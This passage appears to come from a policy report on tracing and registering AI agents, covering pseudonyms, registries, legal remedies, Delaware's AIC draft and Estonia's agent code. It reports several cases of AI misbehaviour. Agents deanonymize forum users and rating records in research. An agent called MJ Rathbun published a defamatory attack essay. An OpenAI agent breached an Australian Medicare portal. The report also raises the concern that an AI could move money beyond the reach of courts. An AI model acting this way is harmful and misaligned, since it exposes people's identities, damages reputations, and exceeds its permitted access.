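Similar content can also link records kept under different pseudonyms. Suppose 40 people flew from Bristol to Edinburgh and back on 12 March, and the broker guesses that the recruiter's unnamed teacher was one of them. If the broker picked a passenger at random, the chance of being right would be 1 in 40. If only two passengers booked wheelchair assistance, the teacher's need for step-free access raises that chance to about 1 in 2. An email address or payment card that appears in both logs would show which passenger was the teacher.

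This kind of matching used to take skilled work, but AI agents can now do much of it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. The researchers gave an agent two of a person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and a pool of 1,000 anonymous records. The agent found the right record 79.2% of the time with GPT-5 and 53% with Claude 4.5, compared with 56% to 60% for an older method built for the task. In another test, an agent with web access named 10 people from 40 AOL search histories, and the researchers confirmed the names from public evidence. They had chosen histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so a random sample would probably have produced fewer names.

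In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had an agent try to identify them by searching the web. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. Still, pseudonyms would protect Nora much better from a broker who sorts millions of logs than from an employer willing to spend a few dollars to identify her.

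### What an agent's requests reveal

Flanagan argues that agents could expose more than web browsing does. A list of visits shows what someone did, but an agent's requests may also show what the person wanted, their constraints and which decisions they were willing to hand over. In Flanagan's example, browsing records show that someone looked at several airlines' websites, while an agent's records show that they asked for a cheap flight that suited a medical condition and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

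No single company needs all of that information. Flanagan worries that engineers are designing ways to pass a user's intentions and authority from one service to the next, and that somebody could combine the information. A website can recognise that a visitor is an agent without learning whose it is, but the details exchanged to establish trust may reveal who the person is.

A well-designed agent would tell the airline only the date, the route and the need for a wheelchair, all of which Nora would have typed into the website anyway. Flanagan's argument therefore applies most strongly to systems that send reasons and limits along with a request. The chain of permissions for Maya's printer is one example, because the shop can read her $500 budget. A landlord who could read Nora's £1,100 limit would have little reason to offer her the flat for £1,000. A bank could check such limits without showing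 them to the seller.

Even the order and timing of an agent's visits to websites can reveal a lot about its user. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that visit 70 to 140 web domains to answer one question. They took the position of an internet provider that sees which domains an agent contacts and when, but not the pages or the question. They recovered over 73% of the content of users' questions, by their own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, they also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits of invented users. Sending decoy questions or visiting fewer revealing sites made the attacks 29% less effective on average.

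An internet provider can do this without an identifier because all of a customer's traffic passes through it. Each website normally sees only the traffic sent to it. If the websites all logged T-6350, they could pool their records and reconstruct much of the same list.

### The accountability surface

How much the logs reveal also depends on how often an agent must identify itself. He and colleagues define the accountability surface as the set of actions for which an identity system creates verified, lasting records linking them to a registered agent. A designer can make this set larger or smaller.

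Suppose Nora's agent spends one 20-minute session on the landlord's letting site. It makes 12 calls (requests such as a search or an application) and sends 60 messages.

| Tracing | Records | What the landlord can prove | What someone who obtains the records learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Nothing about which agent it was | Nothing linked to the agent |
| Per session | 1 | The agent connected on Monday at 10:02 | When it visited |
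| Per call | 12 | It applied for a flat at 10:14 | Every search and request |
| Per message | 60 | It offered £1,050 and promised to keep no pets | The exact words, with proof that they are genuine |

With one record per session, Nora could admit that her agent visited but deny that it applied for the flat. The landlord would have to rely on his own log, which he could have altered. A record for each call would show whether the agent applied, without relying on his log. It also makes revocation faster. A service that checks every call will reject a cancelled agent at the next one, while a thief who has already opened a session might be able to continue until it ends. The Chinese system works per call, but services that don't need accountability can accept calls without proof.

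Signing every message gives the strongest evidence and protects both sides, because the landlord can't change Nora's offer either. But if the records leak, she can't plausibly deny a signed message about her illness. He and colleagues also acknowledge that courts can order services to hand over the records they keep. Those records contain pseudonyms rather than names.

Tracing can be more detailed for some parts of a visit than for others. The agent could sign only the application and the rent offer, which would leave two records and no trace of its searches. That would probably be enough for most disputes over money.

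Pseudonyms can also be short-lived. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested whether engineers could find an agent's faults, such as returning the wrong customer's records, when the logs used new pseudonyms for each run. An independently written diagnostic program corrected all 42 faulty runs in one test. In a larger test of 240 runs, searching the logs for names and identifiers exposed none of the customers whose records the agent had been asked for. But an attacker who knew how many records each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 runs. The customers were invented, and real attackers might not know those totals. Even so, a log without names may need some of its numbers removed.

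### Licence plates and location histories

License plates already make this kind of tracking possible. US law restricts who can get a driver's name from a plate number, but cameras can record the number wherever the car goes. According to the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020), each scan includes the time, the location and a photograph, and some police forces keep scans indefinitely. Software can plot where a car has been, list every car that was at a place or predict a driver's next route. In 2016 and 2017, 173 agencies scanned 2.5 billion plates. By 2020, Los Angeles police had more than 320 million scans, and one company sold access to more than 5 billion.

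Two residents of Norfolk, Virginia, sued over the city's 176 cameras. WHRO (2026), a local broadcaster, reported that the cameras had photographed one resident's car 475 times in four and a half months and the other's 325 times. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled for the city. According to Courthouse News, he found that the residents hadn't shown the cameras could track all of a person's movements. He accepted that a camera network might one day go too far, but said Norfolk's had not yet done so. The residents appealed, and in April the ACLU and other groups filed a brief warning that police combine scans from such cameras in large connected databases (ACLU, *Schmidt v. Norfolk*).

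Judges disagree about how much tracking the Fourth Amendment allows. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a deputy looked up a car, apparently only because it had a California plate. The search returned more than fifty sightings in several states over a month. In October, the judge excluded the evidence and called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". In November, an Alabama judge rejected that reasoning and allowed evidence from plate readers, on the grounds that drivers on public roads can't expect their movements to be private.

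Police have also used the cameras for purposes unrelated to stolen cars. EFF, a digital rights group, has documented police tracking protesters and a person who sought an abortion. The Record reports that officials in some cities have cited immigration enforcement as a concern. Mistakes are common too. In a trial in Vallejo, California, 37% of the alerts from fixed cameras came from misread plates, according to the Brennan Center.

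A digital signature would prevent most such errors, but it would also make an agent's history more reliable and therefore more valuable. Plate cameras cost money to install, while online services already log their visitors. The constitutional limits that US courts are debating apply to the government, so they wouldn't stop companies from pooling their logs.

Deleting data early would help. New Hampshire requires police to erase license plate scans within three minutes unless they are relevant to one of a few police matters, such as a wanted car. A letting site could delete an agent's searches after a few days and keep only signed applications for as long as someone could sue over them.

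### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea tried a related approach to online comments. From July 2007, portals with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify people's identities before letting them post, usually with their national resident registration number. In 2009, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000. Users could still post under a pseudonym, which hid their identity from the public but not from the site. An agent registry would similarly separate owner records from registration proofs.

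The rule had only a modest effect on abuse. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to official figures, but there was no control group, so other changes could explain the drop. Daegon Cho, then at Carnegie Mellon University, found in 2011 that abusive language had fallen somewhat, especially among the most frequent commenters. He also found that commenting dropped at first but later recovered, which counts against the claim that the rule permanently silenced people in general.

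Average participation can recover even if a few people with sensitive things to say stay quiet. In January 2009, prosecutors arrested an economics blogger known as Minerva for spreading false information. He spent more than three months in detention before a court acquitted him. It is unclear how much the real-name rule helped to identify him, but other critics had good reason to worry. Google avoided the rule on YouTube by turning off uploads and comments for users whose country was set to South Korea. Users could get around this by choosing another country.

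In 2011, hackers stole the details of 35 million Nate and Cyworld users, a number equal to about 70% of South Korea's population. The stolen data included encrypted resident registration numbers, which people could hardly ever change at the time. Because many sites used the same number, it could link a person's accounts across them. Sites had already collected these numbers before the 2007 rule, but the rule gave them a legal reason to continue.

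In August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. The judges found no clear fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. They also objected that the rule excluded people without a registration number and exposed everyone's data to theft. They reasoned that authorities could still trace offenders through IP addresses and that victims could sue. The argument about IP addresses is weaker for agents, since an address may lead only to a rented server, but the ruling is still a strong warning against identifying everyone in order to catch a few offenders.

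### Whistleblowers

Suppose a nurse's agent books her shifts through a hospital's staff system and later sends a newspaper evidence that the hospital falsifies waiting times. If the agent shows T-9014 to both and the newspaper's log leaks, the hospital can look up the number in its own records and identify her. The hospital doesn't need to ask the registry who owns the agent, so the registry's rules about court orders and notifying owners don't protect her. A separate pseudonym for the newspaper would prevent the direct match, but for a tip like this it would be safer for the newspaper to accept agents with no identifier.

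### Where a threshold could lie

Most of what agents do gives nobody a reason to find their owners, and services can often manage without knowing an agent's identity, as Flanagan notes. An overloaded website, for example, can limit how many pages any visitor may request.

He and colleagues consider tracing necessary when an agent's action has legal consequences for someone else. This is a better test than a minimum level of autonomy, which Ramil and colleagues use to restrict their model, because a closely supervised agent can empty a bank account, while an independent one that only reads the news is unlikely to harm anyone.

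Under that test, an agent could read public pages and compare prices without an identifier. A service that needed to recognise a returning agent could use a pseudonym that only that service sees. An agent would need a registered pseudonym and a signed record when it bought something on credit, signed a contract or changed somebody else's computer system.

A threshold based only on price would be easy to avoid. If registration began at €100, an agent could place ten orders of €90. Services might also demand identifiers below the threshold because the data is useful for advertising. Governments can easily extend such a rule, as South Korea did when it lowered its threshold from 300,000 visitors to 100,000. A law could forbid services from asking for an identifier they don't need. In Europe, the GDPR already requires companies to collect only the personal data necessary for their purpose.

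Publishing is the hardest case. A platform could require registration only for agents that post or send messages in large numbers. That would deal with spam and leave occasional authors, including whistleblowers, alone, but the rule would have missed MJ Rathbun, which attacked Shambaugh with a single essay.

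## From a traced agent to a remedy

If GitHub had required MJ Rathbun to register, Shambaugh would have had an identifier for the agent that attacked him. He would still have had to use it to get a correction, compensation or an order to stop. Some victims can get a remedy without learning the owner's name, and knowing the name is not always enough to get one.

### The case for attribution

He and colleagues compare four ways of holding agents accountable. Transparency lets operators or the public watch what agents do. Reputation gives each agent a lasting record that others can check before dealing with it. Prevention blocks harmful acts. Attribution lets people reliably trace an agent's act to a specific legal person, but only through due legal process.

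They argue that only attribution carries legal force. A victim could watch everything an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue. Damaging an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and no preventive system catches everything. They limit the argument to acts with legal consequences, such as fraud, injury and broken contracts, and see the other three approaches as valuable complements.

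The argument holds for damages, because a court has to order somebody to pay them. But courts can act before they know who that is. In 2017, after fraudsters had used a company's email to take about £6 million from its bank account, an English judge froze the assets of "persons unknown". The company could then serve the order on banks that had received the money. A victim who has lost €900 may also not care about a judgment if someone else will reimburse them.

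### Help that doesn't need a name

Platforms already provide some of this help. If a customer pays an agent for concert tickets that never arrive, the marketplace or her card company may refund her without telling her who ran the agent. A registry can suspend the agent's identifier, which protects later customers at any service that checks identifiers. Neither a refund nor a suspension is much use to someone the agent harmed outside a platform, such as the target of a false accusation.

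A bond is money that an owner sets aside to pay claims. Suppose T-4821's owner had posted a €5,000 bond, and each of the twelve shops that reported the agent had lost €900. Their claims come to €10,800, so if they share the bond equally, each gets €417, or 46% of its loss. If the registry pays claims in the order they arrive, the first five shops are paid in full, the sixth gets €500 and the other six get nothing. The registry could avoid the shortfall by reserving €900 of the bond for each unpaid order. But the shops would then have to report every order, and the registry would have a list of the owner's purchases.

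Insurance spreads the cost over many owners. If one agent in 1,000 causes a €20,000 loss each year, the insurer has to charge at least €20 a year per agent, plus its expenses. The insurer would know the owner's identity, but the public proof of registration could show only that the agent was insured. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, so a law would probably have to make insurers pay scam victims first and then recover the money from the owner.

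Car insurance shows that such a scheme can still depend on a name. In 2013, a Nissan Micra collided with Bianca Cameron's car in England, and the driver left. The number plate led to the Micra's registered keeper, who hadn't been driving and refused to say who had. The car was insured under a name that the insurer believed was fictitious. The insurer would have had to pay if Cameron had won a judgment against the driver, but in 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't sue a driver whom nobody could identify or notify.

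Cameron could instead have claimed from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which British motor insurers jointly fund to compensate the victims of untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could pay people who would never find the owner of the agent that harmed them, including when the agent was unregistered. But careful owners would be paying for harm caused by careless ones, so the fund would still have a good reason to trace owners where it could.

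### One claim from start to finish

Suppose Priya runs a bakery in York. An agent with the identifier T-7718 posts a review on a restaurant site that requires agents to sign their reviews. The review states that Priya's cakes poisoned eleven guests at a wedding. There was no such wedding, but a hotel reads the review and cancels a £6,000 order.

1. Priya saves the review with its signature, the agent's certificate and that day's registration proof. A screenshot isn't enough to check the signature. She also asks the site to keep its logs, which it might otherwise delete within days.
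2. An expert checks the signature against the public key that was valid when the review appeared. This connects the review to T-7718. If the owner blames a thief, the registry can show whether they had reported a stolen key by then.
3. Priya writes to the owner through the registry's contact relay. She asks for a correction, and for the owner to keep the agent's instructions and logs. She does this only after saving her own evidence, in case the owner starts deleting things.
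4. She asks the site to remove the review and the registry to suspend T-7718. The registry might suspend it for two weeks while the owner responds.
5. The owner doesn't reply. The registry won't name the owner of an agent that has only published something without a court order, so Priya applies for one.
6. She sues the owner for libel. English law requires her to show serious harm to her reputation, and the cancelled order is good evidence of that. The owner can argue that the review was true, or that they weren't responsible for what the agent wrote.

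If the agent had phoned the hotel instead, there might be no signature to check. He and colleagues accept that harms outside signed interactions need conventional evidence, such as phone records or a witness.

Priya also has to hurry, because English law normally gives her only one year to sue for libel. In the United States, a claimant can start a case against "John Doe" before knowing the defendant's name, but many federal courts won't let them substitute the real name once the time limit has passed. A registry that took ten months to answer a request could therefore cause a claimant to lose the chance to sue, even if it granted the request.

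### How courts unmask anonymous defendants

In England, Priya would ask for a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a company that owned a patent on a chemical for animal feed. Importers were infringing the patent, and the customs authority knew who they were, but the company didn't. In 1973, the House of Lords ordered the authority to give the company the importers' names, although the authority had done nothing wrong.

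An applicant must show that someone has arguably committed a wrong, and that she needs the information to act against them. The organisation that holds the information must also have become mixed up in the wrong, even innocently. A registry would probably qualify, since its certificate led the restaurant site to accept the review. The judge then decides whether disclosure is proportionate, taking into account the strength of the claim, the privacy of the person named and whether the applicant could find the name elsewhere. In 2012, the Supreme Court applied this test when the Rugby Football Union wanted to know who was reselling its tickets on the website Viagogo, and upheld an order for the names.

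The applicant normally pays the costs of an innocent organisation that has to answer, and can try to recover them from the wrongdoer later. If the order cost Priya £5,000 altogether, she might reasonably give up on a £6,000 loss.

American judges are more protective of anonymous critics because the First Amendment covers anonymous speech. In 2005, Patrick Cahill, a town councillor in Smyrna, Delaware, wanted the name of someone who had written online about his "obvious mental deterioration". The Delaware Supreme Court required him to try to notify the writer, and to produce enough evidence to get the case to a jury on every point that he could prove without the name. He failed because the court thought readers would take the posts as opinion. A New Jersey court had set a similar test in 2001, which also requires the judge to weigh the strength of the claim against the writer's right to stay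 anonymous.

Judges demand less from people seeking a name when the case isn't mainly about speech. In 2004, a federal judge in New York allowed record companies to obtain the names of 40 people they accused of sharing songs, on the grounds that file sharing had only limited protection as speech. The bookshop with an unpaid invoice would therefore find it easier to get a name than Priya. Shambaugh might have found it harder still, since an American court could well treat accusations of bias and gatekeeping as opinion.

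A registry would shorten the search without changing these tests. Today, a claimant may need one order to get an IP address from a website and another to get the subscriber's name from an internet provider. A registry with a verified owner record could provide the name under one order.

### When the name isn't enough

The owner may not be legally at fault. A company that uses an agent to deal with its own customers will usually have to stand by what the agent tells them. Air Canada tried to avoid this by suggesting in effect that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", an argument the tribunal called remarkable, according to D’Souza (2026), in *Principals*. But if a hobbyist's agent does something unexpected to a stranger, and the stranger sues for negligence, the stranger has to show that the hobbyist didn't take reasonable care. A hobbyist who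 set sensible limits and checked the agent regularly might win.

An owner at fault may have no money, like the student who registers an agent for a scammer. The victim would then have to rely on a bond or insurance policy.

Judgments are harder to enforce against owners abroad, even rich ones. A 2019 Hague convention requires participating countries to enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but not those for defamation. Since 2010, US law has barred American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that don't meet American standards for free speech. If T-7718's owner lived in Texas, Priya would probably have to sue there. A registry could require foreign owners to accept the jurisdiction of a particular court and appoint someone there to receive legal papers, but it couldn't make a Texas court enforce that court's judgment.

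If the owner has died, English law lets most claimants sue the estate. The bookshop could still recover its €900 if the estate had enough money. Libel is an exception, so Priya's claim would end with the owner's death, even if the agent kept posting.

### Agents that nobody owns

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider an agent that can earn money and pay for its own computing, and so might keep running after its owner has died or abandoned it. They compare it to a ship whose owner is out of reach. Under maritime law, a claimant can bring a case against the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the law could similarly let people sue and sanction an agent, without deciding whether it is conscious.

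A ship is easier to seize than an agent because it is in one place and is worth money. Seizing one copy of an agent may achieve nothing if there are others, and the software may have no resale value. The useful targets are the agent's bank balance, its account with a hosting company and any bond. If the agent keeps its money in cryptocurrency and only it has the key, a court may be unable to take the money, though it could still order the hosting company to switch the agent off.

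A registry could stop some agents from becoming ownerless by requiring a living person or an existing company to confirm responsibility for each agent once a year, and suspending the agent if nobody did. The bond would stay in place for, say, another year to cover late claims. An heir who wanted to keep the agent would have to register as its new owner.

### A company for the agent

Arbel and colleagues call their proposed AI-run company an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create a similar entity called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Such a company might run a shop like one in San Francisco where an agent called Luna makes decisions about stock and prices and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

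| | A-corp | Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Identifiable humans | One person or one Delaware business |
| Who learns the owner's name | The registry, and investigators if they need it | Anyone who reads the formation papers |
| Evidence of what the agent did | A digital certificate on every act | A signed record of every act |
| Most the owner can lose | Their stake, with exceptions | Their stake, with exceptions |
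| Minimum capital | None proposed | Set by Delaware's Secretary of State |
| Duration | Permanent | A trial of 30 months |

Both companies could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in their own names. Anything an agent did with an A-corp's certificate would legally be the A-corp's act, so the company couldn't escape liability by blaming a disobedient sub-agent. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability, arguing that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented doesn't deter anyone. Limited liability would also encourage owners to use A-corps. They would keep existing rules that can make owners pay more, such as when an owner moves assets to cheat creditors, and they are open to stricter liability if experience supports it.

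But liability is meant to compensate victims as well as deter harm. If an A-corp with $100 in its account injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian has the same hospital bill whether or not the owner could have prevented the accident. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to avoid A-corps that couldn't cover a loss, but they acknowledge that a pedestrian doesn't choose which agent to deal with.

Delaware's draft addresses this with a capital requirement. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts plus a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or something close to cash. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, and an AIC has $200,000 in assets, including $60,000 in cash, and owes $100,000. It meets the capital requirement, because its assets exceed $150,000 and its cash exceeds $50,000. A court then orders it to pay a victim $400,000. The AIC now owes $500,000 and has $200,000, so if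 its creditors are paid in proportion to what they are owed, the victim gets $160,000.

The draft is unclear about whether the owner would have to pay the rest. One part protects owners from the AIC's debts, including "by way of contribution". Another requires the owner to keep adding money so the AIC meets the capital test, and lets creditors enforce this. After the judgment, the AIC would need more than $550,000 in assets, so the victim could argue that the owner had to add over $350,000. That would remove most of the protection the entity is supposed to offer. An owner would clearly be liable for using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or for letting it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

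Other parts of the draft would help claimants. The law would presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen, so a victim wouldn't have to prove a language model's intent. A registered agent (a human-staffed office in Delaware, not an AI) would receive legal papers. Officials could suspend an AIC immediately, and its owner would need the technical ability to switch off the AI. If a sole owner died and nobody replaced them, the AIC would have to close and pay its debts. However, the draft would leave insurance optional.

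The draft is less useful to outsiders. Businesses that deal with an AIC would receive its owner's contact details and instructions for complaining, but individuals wouldn't, because the draft doesn't count them as counterparties. Someone in Priya's position would have to look up the formation papers. These might name only another Delaware company, whose own formation papers don't have to name its human owners. The state would collect more detail from applicants but exempt it from public records requests. Disputes over an AIC's transactions would have to go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which would make little sense for a foreign hotel owed a few thousand dollars. The owner would also have to keep records for only two years after the trial ends, while some claimants could sue up to three years after the AIC's closure is announced.

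In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that the AIC would give victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". Without it, they expect agents to do business offshore and anonymously, where no court can reach them. But operators who want to avoid courts could still go offshore, and honest ones can already use an ordinary company. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a Delaware corporate lawyer, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to take part.

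The shield is also what critics dislike most. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), the law professor Andrew Baker considers it too generous and poorly justified. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October asking for safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, objects that the plan's two public advocates have a stake in it. As Secretary of State, Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the work with industry. Delaware already gets about a third of its revenue from corporate taxes and fees, and each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. In mid-November, Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill.

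A broader worry is that having a company would give a badly behaved AI money and legal powers that it could later use against people. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could watch and confiscate a company's assets, whereas an AI without a company would look for less visible ways to get resources. This reply is reasonable if the AI keeps its money in the company, but weaker if the AI builds up money there and then moves it where a court can't find it.

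### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government learned of it only in September, as *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A registry wouldn't have helped much in finding someone to hold responsible. The agent was OpenAI's, and OpenAI can afford to pay compensation. The government's problem was that it didn't know about the breach for about three months. WorkOS had the opposite problem in October, when it knew about an intrusion but not who was behind it.

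An identifier might have shortened the delay if software outside the agent's control had signed every request. The portal could then have refused the requests automatically, or its staff could have spotted OpenAI's identifier in the logs and called the company the same day. Neither would have worked if the agent had bypassed the signing software, and the call also depended on somebody looking at the logs.

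A duty to report would probably have done more. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a breach, but it can't report one it hasn't noticed. A registry could require owners to warn anyone whose system their agent has entered without permission, perhaps within 72 hours of finding out. This would work better for a company that monitors its agents than for a hobbyist who never reads the logs. Once OpenAI had reported the breach, signed requests would also have let Australian investigators compare the company's account of what the agent opened with the portal's records.

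## Who runs the registers

A rule requiring court approval to release an owner's name is useful only if somebody applies it. The organisation that runs a register decides which owners to accept, who may open their records and when to cancel an identifier. A state can run a register itself or license private firms to do it. An industry consortium can write its own rules, and a public blockchain can operate with no one in charge.

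| Operator | Who can issue identifiers | Who can see the owner's name | Who can cancel | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | A government agency | The agency, and anyone the law admits | The agency | Courts and parliament |
| Licensed private firms | Any firm with a licence | The firm, and people with a lawful claim | The firm or its regulator | The regulator and the courts |
| Industry consortium | Firms that accept its rules | Usually the firm that signed up the owner | The firm or the central registry | Members, large services that stop accepting its identifiers, and courts |
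| Public blockchain | Anyone who pays the fee | Everyone or no one, depending on what the owner publishes | Whoever holds the owner's key | Almost nobody |

### Estonia's agent code

On 17 June 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan by the advisory board Eesti.ai to give AI agents a state-recognised digital identity, which he said would be a world first. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs*, the plan aimed to let software act for a person or company without borrowing all of a human's credentials, rights and data.

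Estonia's plan for AI agents extends something Estonians already use, according to *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026). Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, writes that some newspapers misunderstood the plan when they reported that Estonia was about to give bots legal rights. Every resident has an 11-digit personal code, and state registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it. The code appears on invoices and class lists, but it isn't enough to log in. Estonians can also authorise each other to act. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in as herself, and the tax portal's records show which company she acts for, what she may do and when her authority ends. If the company's owner gives an AI agent the same job, the agent normally uses the owner's login, so the portal can't distinguish the agent from the owner.

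Ilves described the design as it stood in August, stressing that this was his personal view and not government policy. A person would request a second code in the same format, probably starting with 9, and then attach permissions to it. The state would keep the code in a separate register. The code would belong to the person's software in general, so it could stay the same however often they replaced an agent. Taavi Kotka, another former chief information officer, had pointed out that somebody might run dozens of agents in a day and would need only one such identity.

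The government's version in September was broader. As Tähismaa (2026), in *Ministeerium*, reported, citizens, residents and e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital ID) could register if they wanted to, and one person could have several agents for different purposes. Estonia's Information System Authority would build the register. The government was preparing three trials, in which agents would:

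- summarise a person's blood tests from the past ten years, using data from the national health insurance fund;
- file two kinds of tax return, one for VAT and one for payroll taxes;
- pay bills from a bank account within set limits.

Liina Vahtras, the minister for economy and industry, argued that the state had to set rules because agents would soon do much of people's routine paperwork. Services have no common way to check whether a person or an agent is using them, what the agent may do and who answers for it. Under her plan, someone could let an agent pay bills of up to €100 and confirm larger ones personally. A bank could set its own limits or refuse agents altogether. She hoped the rest of Europe would copy the system and that Estonia would become the best place to start a company in the age of AI.

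By late October, the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reported that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each, and that the government would see how this worked before going further. Limiting registration to individuals is awkward for the tax trial, because businesses file most VAT and payroll returns. An agent that files them would presumably have to rely on its owner's authority to act for a company.

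The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft law. The Estonian business newspaper Delovye Vedomosti (2026) reported criticism from practitioners, lawyers and state agencies. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous in its current form, and advised ministries not to approve it. Arne Ansper, a development manager there, said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to log in and sign that was as strong as an Estonian ID card. If its security were weaker and its owner gave it broad powers, an attacker could use the agent to bypass the card's security.

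Estonia's data protection regulator questioned what an entry in the register could prove, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent's leash in the receiving system*. The doubt is reasonable, because Estonian codes aren't secret and a stranger could enter someone else's. The agent would also have to sign each tax return with a digital key. The state already issues suitable keys to people and could issue them to agents too. Without them, a tax office would have little evidence against an owner who denied involvement.

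The State Chancellery was the only government body, ministries included, that had approved the draft by the deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November that would add the agent code to the Public Information Act. According to Delovye Vedomosti, supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, which debates bills in three readings, must still approve the bill. The press had reported no vote by early December. Estonia holds a parliamentary election in March 2027, and any bill the outgoing parliament hasn't passed will lapse, so the government has little time.

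The agent code would provide recourse much better than it would protect privacy, because services could check whom an agent was acting for. This would make little difference to a tax office, a health fund or a bank, which already know their customers. It would matter more if bookshops and letting sites began to ask for the code, since they could then match their logs with one another. The law could reserve the code for services that must identify their customers.

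A state register has advantages. The state is unlikely to go out of business, and an agent's owner can challenge its decisions in court. For many state registers, Estonians can also see on a government website which institutions have looked up their data, and an agent register could offer the same. But the same state also runs the police and the tax office, so owners' protection depends on courts that are willing to rule against it.

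### China's guidance documents

A government can also influence registers by writing standards for other organisations. China's GB/Z 185-2026 standards cover connections between agents. The prefix "GB/Z" marks guidance, while "GB/T" marks a recommended standard and "GB" a mandatory one, so the GB/Z 185-2026 standards don't bind anyone by themselves. They could become binding in practice if a regulation, a government tender or a large platform's contract required companies to follow them. They are separate from China's identity layer, which divides owners' records between two government bodies.

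### Firms with a licence

Europe already has licensed private firms that vouch for people's identities online. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a company that wants to issue "qualified" certificates for electronic signatures needs approval from a national supervisor. An outside auditor must inspect it at least every two years, at the company's expense. Each country publishes a machine-readable list of approved companies, and the supervisor can remove a company from it.

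The regulation also makes these companies pay for damage they cause deliberately or through negligence. If somebody sues a qualified provider, the provider has to prove that it wasn't at fault. Under a similar rule for agent registries, the hotel could claim its loss from a registry that had accepted an obviously false passport, which would give the registry a financial reason to check passports properly.

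In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, put forward a draft of the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act (AI AGENT Act), which would combine a government register with private inspectors. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reported that the bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would set the standards, certified reviewers would check agents against them, and each registered agent would be linked to its human operator.

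Warner released the text as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then dies, and its supporters have to introduce it again.

A register of trusted agents records both who is responsible for an agent and whether the agent is trusted. The travel firm might be easy to find and have plenty of money, but its agent could still fail a review for favouring hotels that paid commission. A consumer would probably want to know that. But if the FTC kept both facts in one entry, removing the agent for bad conduct might also remove the public link to its operator just when customers needed it. The FTC could avoid this by keeping the entry and marking the agent as no longer trusted.

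If agents' developers choose and pay the reviewers, lenient reviewers will get more work, the weakness Edelman found in TRUSTe's privacy seals. The FTC could assign reviewers at random, or re-examine a sample of their decisions and withdraw certification from reviewers that approved bad agents.

Licensed firms can also fail. RegisterFly, an American domain registrar, collapsed in early 2007 during a dispute between its owners, and many customers could no longer renew or move their domains. ICANN cancelled its accreditation and arranged for GoDaddy to take over about 850,000 names. ICANN then began requiring registrars to deposit copies of their customer data with an outside company. An agent registry would need a similar deposit so that victims could still trace an agent's owner if the registry went bankrupt and its files were lost. The copy should be encrypted so that the company storing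 it can't read the owners' names.

### A consortium's rules

The Agent Name Service belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit with corporate members, and DNSid comes from a company founded by a domain business. Neither needs a new law. Companies can agree on technical rules faster than parliaments can, and those rules can apply in every country from the start.

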